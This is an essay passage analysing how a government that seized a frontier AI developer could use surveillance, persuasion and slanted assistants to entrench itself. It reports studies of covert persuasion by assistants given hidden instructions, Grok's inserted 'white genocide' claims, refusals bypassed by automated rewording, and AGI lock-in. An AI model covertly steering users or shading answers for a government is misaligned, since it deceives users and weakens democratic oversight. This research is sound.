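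The essay's other two reasons are harder to answer. Once citizens know what the system looks for, they wear masks, invent code words or leave their phones at home. Officials also feed the system bad data, underreporting trouble when their superiors want calm and exaggerating it when those superiors want vigilance.

China's pandemic controls show both the power and the limits of such systems. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their health codes red, which marked them as infection risks. In November of that year, people across the country still protested against the lockdowns, many of them holding blank sheets of paper so that there were no words to censor. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but it was still able to find and detain some of the protesters afterwards.

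Surveillance can even encourage opposition, according to a mathematical model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*. Citizens in the model expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and give them more reason to act.

### Governments that fell anyway

Bangladesh is a good test because its government had invested heavily in surveillance and then fell to protesters. Between 2015 and 2025 the country spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance and spyware technologies, according to a Tech Global Institute investigation covered by Dhaka Stream. A national monitoring centre intercepted communications without warrants, and the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025) cites a finding that the police and intelligence services had "extensive and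 unchecked access" to what it collected. People adapted by censoring themselves on public platforms and moving to encrypted messaging, according to Diya's *Beyond the Shadows*.

In the summer of 2024, a student protest over government job quotas grew into an uprising against Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. OONI's *The Longest Silence* documents repeated internet shutdowns by the authorities over 22 days. Shutdowns affect everyone, and they cut off messages that officials would want to monitor. A government that could reliably identify the organisers would have had less need for them. Security forces killed hundreds of people, and Hasina fled on 5 August. By that December, according to Human Rights Watch, the new administration had confirmed at least 858 deaths. Later estimates put the toll at about 1,400.

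*Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026) recounts how protesters also brought down the governments of Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. In Nepal, a ban on social media set off the revolt, and the government fell two days later. Neither case is much of a test of surveillance without a record, like the one for Bangladesh, of what surveillance tools the government had bought and how it used them. Syria's Bashar al-Assad, whose intelligence agencies were feared, fell in December 2024, but to an armed rebellion that already held territory those agencies could not reach.

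After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the hijab rules, but many women kept defying the rules. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived, which Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute to extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras did not stop the crowds from forming, and the government still needed thousands of men willing to shoot.

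These uprisings disprove the claim that surveillance makes mass opposition impossible, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it makes opposition less likely. Successful uprisings are widely reported, but nobody can list the protests that never happened because police visited the organiser first. The Chinese studies come closer to measuring these prevented protests. Bangladesh's monitoring centre also did most of its work before language models could cheaply read what it collected.

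Surveillance seems least able to prevent large, sudden protests, because so many people join at once that identifying them is of little immediate use. It is a bigger threat to slower work such as building a party, running a union or preparing a court case. An incumbent who wants to avoid losing an election may worry more about that work than about protests.

### What American law allows

Patel, who agrees with Anthropic that existing law has not kept up with AI, says that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant.

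The US Constitution protects some of the personal data that companies hold, but not all of it. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the contents of emails are protected, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police usually need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company.

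These rulings limit what officials can force a company to hand over, but they leave a gap for data that companies sell. Government agencies have bought location and internet data from commercial brokers without warrants, on the theory that they may buy what anyone else can. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

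Police can also get around rules on collecting data. Flock Safety, a private company, has installed licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found that informal sharing between local camera owners and the police lets federal agencies get around state laws on the data. Officers have to record why they search the data, but they often give reasons too vague for an auditor to check.

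American law has specific protections for political activity. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people use their First Amendment rights, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama could not force a civil rights group to reveal its members. However, the Privacy Act makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, and officials might read that exception broadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency collected the phone records of nearly everyone in the country under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency argued that all the records were relevant because some might prove useful. A secret court approved the programme. Most Americans learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended it two years later.

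### How much would a frontier developer add?

A government can build an oppressive surveillance system without a frontier developer. Sania and colleagues studied six AI systems in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China, and concluded that authoritarian uses do not depend on highly capable models. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities gathered faces, medical data, phone locations and other records on the Uyghur minority, but used simple rules to decide whom to detain. The Moscow metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and many past protesters said officers had arrested them just before big public holidays, before any protest had begun.

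The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them, and it does not measure how much repression each one caused. But it does show that police can do serious harm with ordinary software, linked databases and no effective oversight. Seizing OpenAI or Anthropic would add almost nothing to a system for matching faces or licence plates. Patel expects open-weight models to be capable enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest.

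A developer's models would help more with difficult cases. In the LinkedIn test by Lermen and colleagues, letting the model reason for longer made no real difference when a 10% error rate was acceptable, but it raised the share of people found from 36% to 45% when only 1% of guesses could be wrong. A government needs that accuracy if it wants to stop a few organisers quietly, without angering thousands of innocent people. It would also want a model that never refuses. In the test on scientists' interviews, the agent refused or gave no answer in 22 of 33 cases, but officials who controlled the developer could train the refusals away.

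The developer's stored conversations would help the government most, because they could reveal what encryption hides. Bangladeshis who moved to encrypted apps hid their messages from the monitoring centre. Someone who does the same in the United States may still ask an AI assistant to draft a leaflet, translate a speech or explain what permits a march requires. In Granovetter's town, the government could use such requests to identify the second protester before the first starts protesting. Organisers who knew that the government could read their conversations could reduce this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

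## How far could control of AI models shape what people believe?

People who use an AI assistant to draft leaflets may also ask it whether the president broke the law. A government that controlled the assistant could read the question and change the answer. It could also use AI more openly, to write propaganda or run chatbots that argue with voters. Seizing a developer would help much more with some of these activities than with others.

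### Propaganda written by AI

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests which models will write propaganda, using claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. Each week the researchers' system scans about a million items and picks 50 harmful claims that its fact-checks have not confirmed as true. The researchers then ask 17 models from eight providers to write social media posts promoting each claim. They word the request in four ways, from a plain instruction to one that tells the model to act as a news influencer or campaigner.

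A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse. In July 2026 the scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the claim in 44.5% of its responses but never exaggerated it. Mistral's three models made the claims more harmful more than 60% of the time, often by inventing details. Larger models were not reliably safer. Some of Haiku's high score came from general caution, since it wrote a straightforward post for only 70% of a set of harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

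The tests were all in English, and they measured what models will write, not what readers will believe. But they show that a government could get its propaganda written without seizing a developer, since Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, repeated the claims 78% of the time. Getting people to read propaganda and change their minds is harder. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choices at less than one percentage point. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give voters more time to read them.

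### Persuasion in conversation

Conversation with an AI model has a larger effect than advertising, at least when researchers pay people to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive chat. The figures for GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 were 10.5 and 9.1. Chatting with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

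The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Training mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. A government's files on its citizens might therefore do little to help it persuade them, although the researchers gave the models only demographic details and stated opinions, which reveal much less than years of private conversations.

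The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims.

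Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Vargiu and Nai, the chats moved support by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, but the models still made some false claims, and they made more when arguing for right-wing candidates.

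Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, according to Scientific American. Opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one participant in ten changed whom they said they would vote for, compared with one in 25 in the United States (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand suggests that Americans moved less because they already knew so much about Harris and Trump. If he is right, an incumbent would find it easier to change voters' views of a little-known challenger than their views of the incumbent.

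Newer models persuade people too, but most of the effect wears off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human experts in almost 19,000 conversations. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. They lost their advantage over the debaters when they were limited to a person's message length and writing speed. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An incumbent who relied on single conversations would need to hold them shortly before the vote.

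Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI chats raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. An incumbent might therefore gain more by using AI to get lukewarm supporters to act than to convert opponents, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

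An opposition party can use the same methods, because anyone could rent or download most of these models. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that controlled a developer could still gain an advantage by training the developer's models to argue for the president and decline to argue for anyone else. In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence in this way even if everyone had equal access to it.

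### Changing the assistant people already use

A campaign has to find people willing to argue with its chatbot, but a popular assistant already has hundreds of millions of users. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments, which was hard to miss. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work better.

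Researchers built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the test began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single chat with a bot that openly argued against their view.

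Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as a single open argument did (0.36). On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion made a difference of roughly 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open argument. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested questions to create more. However, people whose habits exposed them to more arguments about basic income were no more persuaded.

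Part of the gap may exist because an argument's effect fades with time. The researchers measured the open argument's effect immediately, while a hidden argument could have come weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the hidden argument in the 24 hours before that survey, its effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the overall figure, but the difference may partly reflect how those people differed from the other participants.

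This is the best evidence so far against the fear of quiet mass persuasion, but it concerns an assistant that adds an argument users didn't ask for. An incumbent who wanted to bury a scandal would care more about how the assistant replied when users asked about it. In another experiment, which is closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer can therefore change the opinions of people who ask about a subject.

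Few conversations are about elections, though. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and that users asked for advice on how to vote in 0.01%. Politics, policy and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75%. At the 0.51% rate, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have about a 40% chance of discussing elections or voting at least once. A major scandal might raise that rate, but people who ask about politics tend to have the firmest opinions.

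People may keep using a captured assistant even if they notice its bias. In the eight-week study, users whose assistant had hidden instructions rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as other users during the experiment. Warning people about bias can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians, cut the persuasive effect by 28%. It also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

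Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after the warning, so a captured assistant would lose some of its influence if people discovered its bias, but not all of it. A court finding or a leaked order from the president might reduce that influence much more than a short message in a survey, but the president's own supporters might not mind the bias.

### Models built under state rules

China is the closest observed case of a government shaping what AI assistants tell people. Its rules require generative AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests on ten models. Four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two were small open-weight models. The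 researchers used prompts in English, Chinese and French, but ran their main experiment in English and repeated it in Chinese on the Chinese models.

In that experiment, the researchers wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They then changed only the place names and the word for the government. This table shows how often the models refused in English.

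| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

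The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of mobilisation requests even when the aim was to support the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese internet censors, who often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although most of them could distinguish criticism from mobilisation when asked.

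Refusals were easier to notice in English than in Chinese. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. These answers might, for instance, add heavy qualifications or recommend official channels, and a user may not realise that the model has withheld anything.

The experiment cannot show that Chinese law caused these patterns, and American models also refused more often when the subject was China. An automated search for rewordings of the same request bypassed 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals in English. But most people would not try dozens of rewordings, so the refusals could still discourage many would-be organisers.

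In a similar test in *InfoOps Bench*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote straightforward posts for 96% of harmless claims but only 18% of well-founded claims critical of China. Not all Chinese models show such a large gap. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 wrote straightforward posts for 99% of the harmless claims and 92% of those critical of China.

A government can also influence models through their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for material matching Chinese state-coordinated media (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

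To see whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on additional state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. They also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters who did not know the purpose of the comparison judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Messing, a co-author, repeated the audits on newer models and found the same pattern.

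The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and Llama 2 is a small, old model. But the training experiment shows that a small amount of text can change a model's answers. A government that relies on its newspapers to influence AI has to wait for developers to collect the articles. If it controlled a developer, it could choose the training text itself, or train the model directly to give the answers it wanted.

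Neither Liu and colleagues nor Waight and colleagues measured whether the answers changed users' opinions. Even if they persuade no one, the Chinese models' refusals could help a government by making it harder to write a petition or plan a march. An assistant also answers each user privately, so people who learn about a scandal from one instead of the evening news may not know how many others have heard about it, even if the answers are honest. In Peru, television was dangerous to the government partly because viewers knew that others had seen the same broadcast.

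### A two-point shift in a close election

Suppose 10 million people vote and an incumbent is about to lose 49% to 51%, a gap of 200,000 votes. If AI moved 2% of all voters, or 200,000 people, from the challenger to the incumbent, the incumbent would win 51% to 49%. The margin changes by four points because each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other.

The 2-to-3-point change in Lin and colleagues' American experiment was in how warmly people rated the candidates, and only among those who had the conversation. This calculation treats it as a change in votes. The table then reduces it to account for limited exposure, fading of the effect and replies from the other side. The percentages are illustrative assumptions.

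| | Cautious case | Case that favours the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among people who have the conversation | 2 points | 2 points |
| Voters who have it | 30%, leaving 0.6 points | 60%, leaving 1.2 points |
| Effect left on election day | One third, leaving 0.2 points | 80%, leaving 0.96 points |
| Effect left after the other side replies | Half, leaving 0.1 points | All, leaving 0.96 points |
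| Voters who switch | 10,000 | 96,000 |
| Deficit the incumbent could overcome | Just under 20,000 votes | Just under 192,000 votes |

The incumbent still loses in both cases, by 180,000 votes in the cautious one and by 8,000 in the other. Some elections are much closer than that. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. An incumbent can't plan on such a narrow result, but control of a popular assistant would improve the incumbent's odds of winning whenever one occurred.

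As a rough check, the eight-week experiment found a shift of about 1 point across all the assistant's users, including those who never saw the argument. If 40% of voters used the captured assistant, the shift across the whole electorate would be about 0.4 points, which is between the two cases in the table. But the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect it to be smaller in a prominent election than on a policy few people have thought about.

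### What would make the effect large enough?

An incumbent who is ten points behind could not win through persuasion on the scale of these experiments. The effect would matter most in a race within a point or two, and if people talked to the assistant in the final days, when their opinions would have little time to drift back. It would also be larger on subjects that voters know little about. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points. Opinions of a new challenger, a judge seeking re-election or a proposal to abolish term limits may be easier to change than opinions of a famous president.

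Voters would also have to bring the subject up, because in the experiments, slanted replies to people discussing a topic worked much better than arguments inserted into conversations about other things. A breaking scandal, or confusion about where and how to vote, could lead millions of people to ask the same assistant the same question in a single week. If the assistant told them that the evidence was disputed, or left out the most damaging part, many might not look further.

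How many people looked further would depend on what other sources they could easily consult. As long as Americans can switch to another assistant or read a newspaper, the next source they check could expose a slanted answer. But shortly before an election, the incumbent might be able to subject the captured assistant's main rivals to a ban like the one on Claude Fable 5. Voters would then have fewer places to check that assistant's answers.

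## When would a seizure become hard to reverse?

An incumbent who seized a frontier AI developer could still be removed at first. Courts and legislatures would still be working, and officials would need time to learn what they could do with the developer's models and records. But the incumbent would be weakening the means of undoing the seizure, perhaps by identifying organisers, slanting a popular assistant's answers or replacing officials with obedient software, so whether the seizure ended would depend on which side moved faster.

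### Two rates

A simple formula illustrates this race, though nobody has measured either of its inputs. Suppose that just after the seizure, the chance of reversal is r per month. If r is 0.2, that is roughly a one-in-five chance in the first month. As the incumbent weakens the checks, the monthly rate shrinks at a decay rate of d, so after t months it is r × exp(−dt). Adding up this rate over all future months gives r/d, so the chance that nobody ever reverses the seizure is exp(−r/d).

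This table uses r = 0.2 throughout.

| Decay rate (d) | Time for the monthly rate to halve | Chance of reversal within a year | Chance of reversal ever | Chance of reversal ever, if the seizure has already lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 months | 75% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.4 | Under 2 months | 39% | 39% | Under 1% |

If the checks keep their full strength, the seizure is certain to be reversed eventually. Truman's 55 days in control of the steel mills fit the top row, because the mills gave him no way to weaken the courts. In the bottom row, more than 90% of the reversals that ever happen come in the first six months, so opponents who waited that long for more evidence would miss most of their chance to reverse the seizure.

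The chance of eventual reversal depends only on the ratio of r to d. Halving r, perhaps by getting the legislature's approval beforehand, therefore helps an incumbent as much as doubling d, the speed at which the checks decay.

Real events would be less smooth. Elections come on fixed dates, and a scandal can strengthen the checks for a while. Different checks would also weaken at different speeds, and over longer periods one check that lasts can matter more than several strong ones that fail early. If the bottom row included one more way of reversing the seizure, with a steady chance of 1% a month that the incumbent could not reduce, the chance of reversal within four years would rise from 39% to 62%, and the chance within ten years would rise to 82%.

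### What sets the rates

The starting rate, r, depends on how many people can act against the seizure and how soon. It would be highest if a president acted alone, against owners who objected in public, a few months before an election. It would be lower if Congress had authorised the takeover or the owners had accepted a good price. If the government took control quietly, through special shares or pressure on managers, r might start close to zero because few people would know it had happened. Courts can also be slow even when the injured company sues at once. Anthropic's litigation over the supply chain label is still unresolved after almost nine months.

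The decay rate, d, depends on how the incumbent uses the developer. If officials used the models only to design aircraft parts, d would stay near zero. Searching users' conversations for organisers would raise d quickly, since language models can already identify some anonymous writers for a few dollars each. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment had little effect, so persuasion would probably weaken voters' judgement much more slowly. Control of physical force would shift more slowly still, because robots cannot yet do the work of soldiers.

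The two rates also affect each other. An incumbent who moved fast against opponents might provoke strikes and resignations that raised the chance of reversal. Moving slowly would attract less attention but leave more time for a court to rule. The formula does not determine which approach would work better, and an incumbent might not know.

### One broken step in every path

Reversing a seizure would require specific people to take specific steps, although the formula treats reversal as a matter of chance. A recovery path is a sequence of such steps. Here are three simplified examples.

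| Recovery path | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit | An owner sues, a judge rules against the government, and officials obey the ruling |
| Budget | A majority of legislators cut off the money, and officials obey the cut |
| Election | A challenger organises, voters learn what has happened, election workers count honestly, and officials obey the winner |

An incumbent could block every path in this table by breaking just one step in each. Mathematicians call a set that includes at least one item from every list a hitting set, and the practical question is how small it can be. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, raise this question about AI agents that run a military's computing systems. They argue that dividing up control of those systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every recovery path. They analyze a small hypothetical system and make no claims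 about politics, but the idea also applies to a seizure.

In the table, an incumbent could block all three paths by blocking one step, because each path ends with officials obeying somebody other than the incumbent. A civil service loyal only to the incumbent is so dangerous because its officials would refuse to take that step. If the paths didn't share it, the incumbent would have to block each one separately, for example by buying off the owner, holding a majority in the legislature and corrupting the count.

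A seizure can still be reversed as long as at least one recovery path depends on no step the incumbent controls. The incumbent controls a step if they can make it fail at will. For example, a president who leads the majority party influences the legislature but does not control it if enough members might break ranks.

A path can fail the test even if every institution on it looks independent. Suppose the president cannot dismiss an appeals court's judges, but the court's clerks research cases with the seized developer's AI assistant. Or suppose a newspaper that would publish a leak keeps its reporters' notes on servers that the incumbent's hackers can read. Both institutions keep their legal powers, but officials could interfere with a step that each relies on. If the court knew about the problem, it could fix it by changing its software.

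Passing the test does not make reversal likely, since the only surviving path might require a million people to stop work for a month. But such a path could still provide the steady 1% a month in the earlier example, and the incumbent would have to worry about it every year.

### Would it last?

Most entrenched rulers lose power eventually. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Tanzania's army drove out Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979. Spain held free elections less than two years after its dictator, Francisco Franco, died in office.

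Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work people can, could remove these limits. Computers can store a detailed record of a ruler's goals and copy it without errors. AI systems could pursue those goals after the ruler died, without the gradual change that comes when one generation of officials replaces another. They could also watch for rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

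One government's seizure of one company would fall far short of that, because other countries would still have their own armies and AI developers. The argument also concerns what would be technically feasible, and it depends on AI that keeps pursuing the goals people gave it, which developers cannot yet guarantee. But it does weaken the common reassurance that old age eventually ends even the most secure ruler's power.

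Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. They say that anyone predicting permanence must also explain why the available means of correction would fail and why nobody could restore them. A society's failure to recover by a certain date is not enough. They are writing about humanity losing control of its future, but their reasoning also applies to a single country. Fujimori looked secure in early 2000, almost eight years after his self-coup, but was out of office by the end of the year.

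Their objection also applies to the formula. When d is 0.4, it gives a 61% chance that the seizure never ends, but only if the checks keep decaying at the same rate forever. A constant rate might be a reasonable assumption for a year or two, but over 30 years the incumbent or a chosen successor would have to keep ahead of new rivals, new technology and foreign governments. The argument that state control would entrench the incumbent is therefore much stronger for the next few elections than for the next few centuries. An incumbent who stayed ten years longer than voters wanted could still do great harm, even if a free election followed.

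### A lead of three to seven months

How quickly an incumbent could weaken the checks depends partly on how long the seized models would stay better than everyone else's. Opponents could use open-weight models to find flaws in their own software or to check what a captured assistant told voters, and no government can recall every downloaded copy.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI ability and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US president who barred American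 companies from hosting Chinese models could therefore roughly double the gap for anyone who obeyed.

The gap between open-weight models and the leading models has been fairly steady. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI later put the average since January 2026 at four months. Public tests may make open-weight models look closer than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, and a government that seized a developer would get those too.

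Hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models and found it six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap widened again.

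A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, no longer think it possible to keep powerful AI hacking tools away from malicious users. If the agencies are right, an incumbent could not keep such tools to itself for long either.

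The size of these gaps limits the incumbent's advantage at any moment, but not how long the advantage lasts. If the seized developer kept improving at the same pace as everyone else, it would still be three months ahead after three years. Its advantage would end only if it slowed down. Defenders could use an open-weight model to find a flaw that the incumbent had discovered half a year earlier, but by then the incumbent might have used the flaw to read a judge's email and moved on to newer ones.

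Having the weights is also not enough to serve a whole country. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Releasing the weights lets other companies host a model on their own machines. But Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10% to China. Most of the computers that could run a replacement for a captured assistant are therefore where a US president could pressure their owners. A newsroom or a small party would need far fewer computers than a whole country.

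Nor would catching up take away users' stored conversations, which the government could go on searching with an old model.

### What a seizure would do to the developer's pace

A government that seized one developer would start with little or no lead over the others. In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's own index that month. With competitors this close, a company that lost a few months of progress would fall behind.

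Nobody has measured how a seizure would affect a frontier developer's pace, because no government has seized one. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown. Engineers could resign, and rivals would hire them. Customers who distrusted the government could switch to other developers. Security rules might shut out foreign staff, as the Fable 5 directive did.

Even a moderate slowdown would eventually erase the seized company's lead, but an incumbent could do a great deal before then. If open-weight developers kept their present pace and the company progressed half as fast as before, a lead of 93 days would last about six months, and a lead of six and a half months in hacking would last 13 months. If the company slowed by only a fifth, the same leads would last about 15 months and more than two and a half years.

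A government could also make up for some of the losses. It could give the company more compute, force other developers to share their work, or slow rivals by restricting their releases. State control does not always ruin technical projects. The Manhattan Project, run by the US Army, built an atomic bomb in about three years. Open-weight developers can also train on answers from the best closed models, so some of them might slow down if the seized company stopped serving the public.

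Falling behind in AI development would hurt the incumbent most where having the best model matters, as in advanced hacking, or where users can compare assistants and switch. It would make little difference to monitoring camera footage or sorting messages.

### Slow offices

A government that seized a capable model might still take a long time to use it well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's abilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Government offices have to connect models to old databases, rewrite procedures and train staff, some of whom may not want to help. Departments that relied on Claude got up to six months to stop using it after the president's ban, and switching suppliers is a much smaller change than automating a tax agency.

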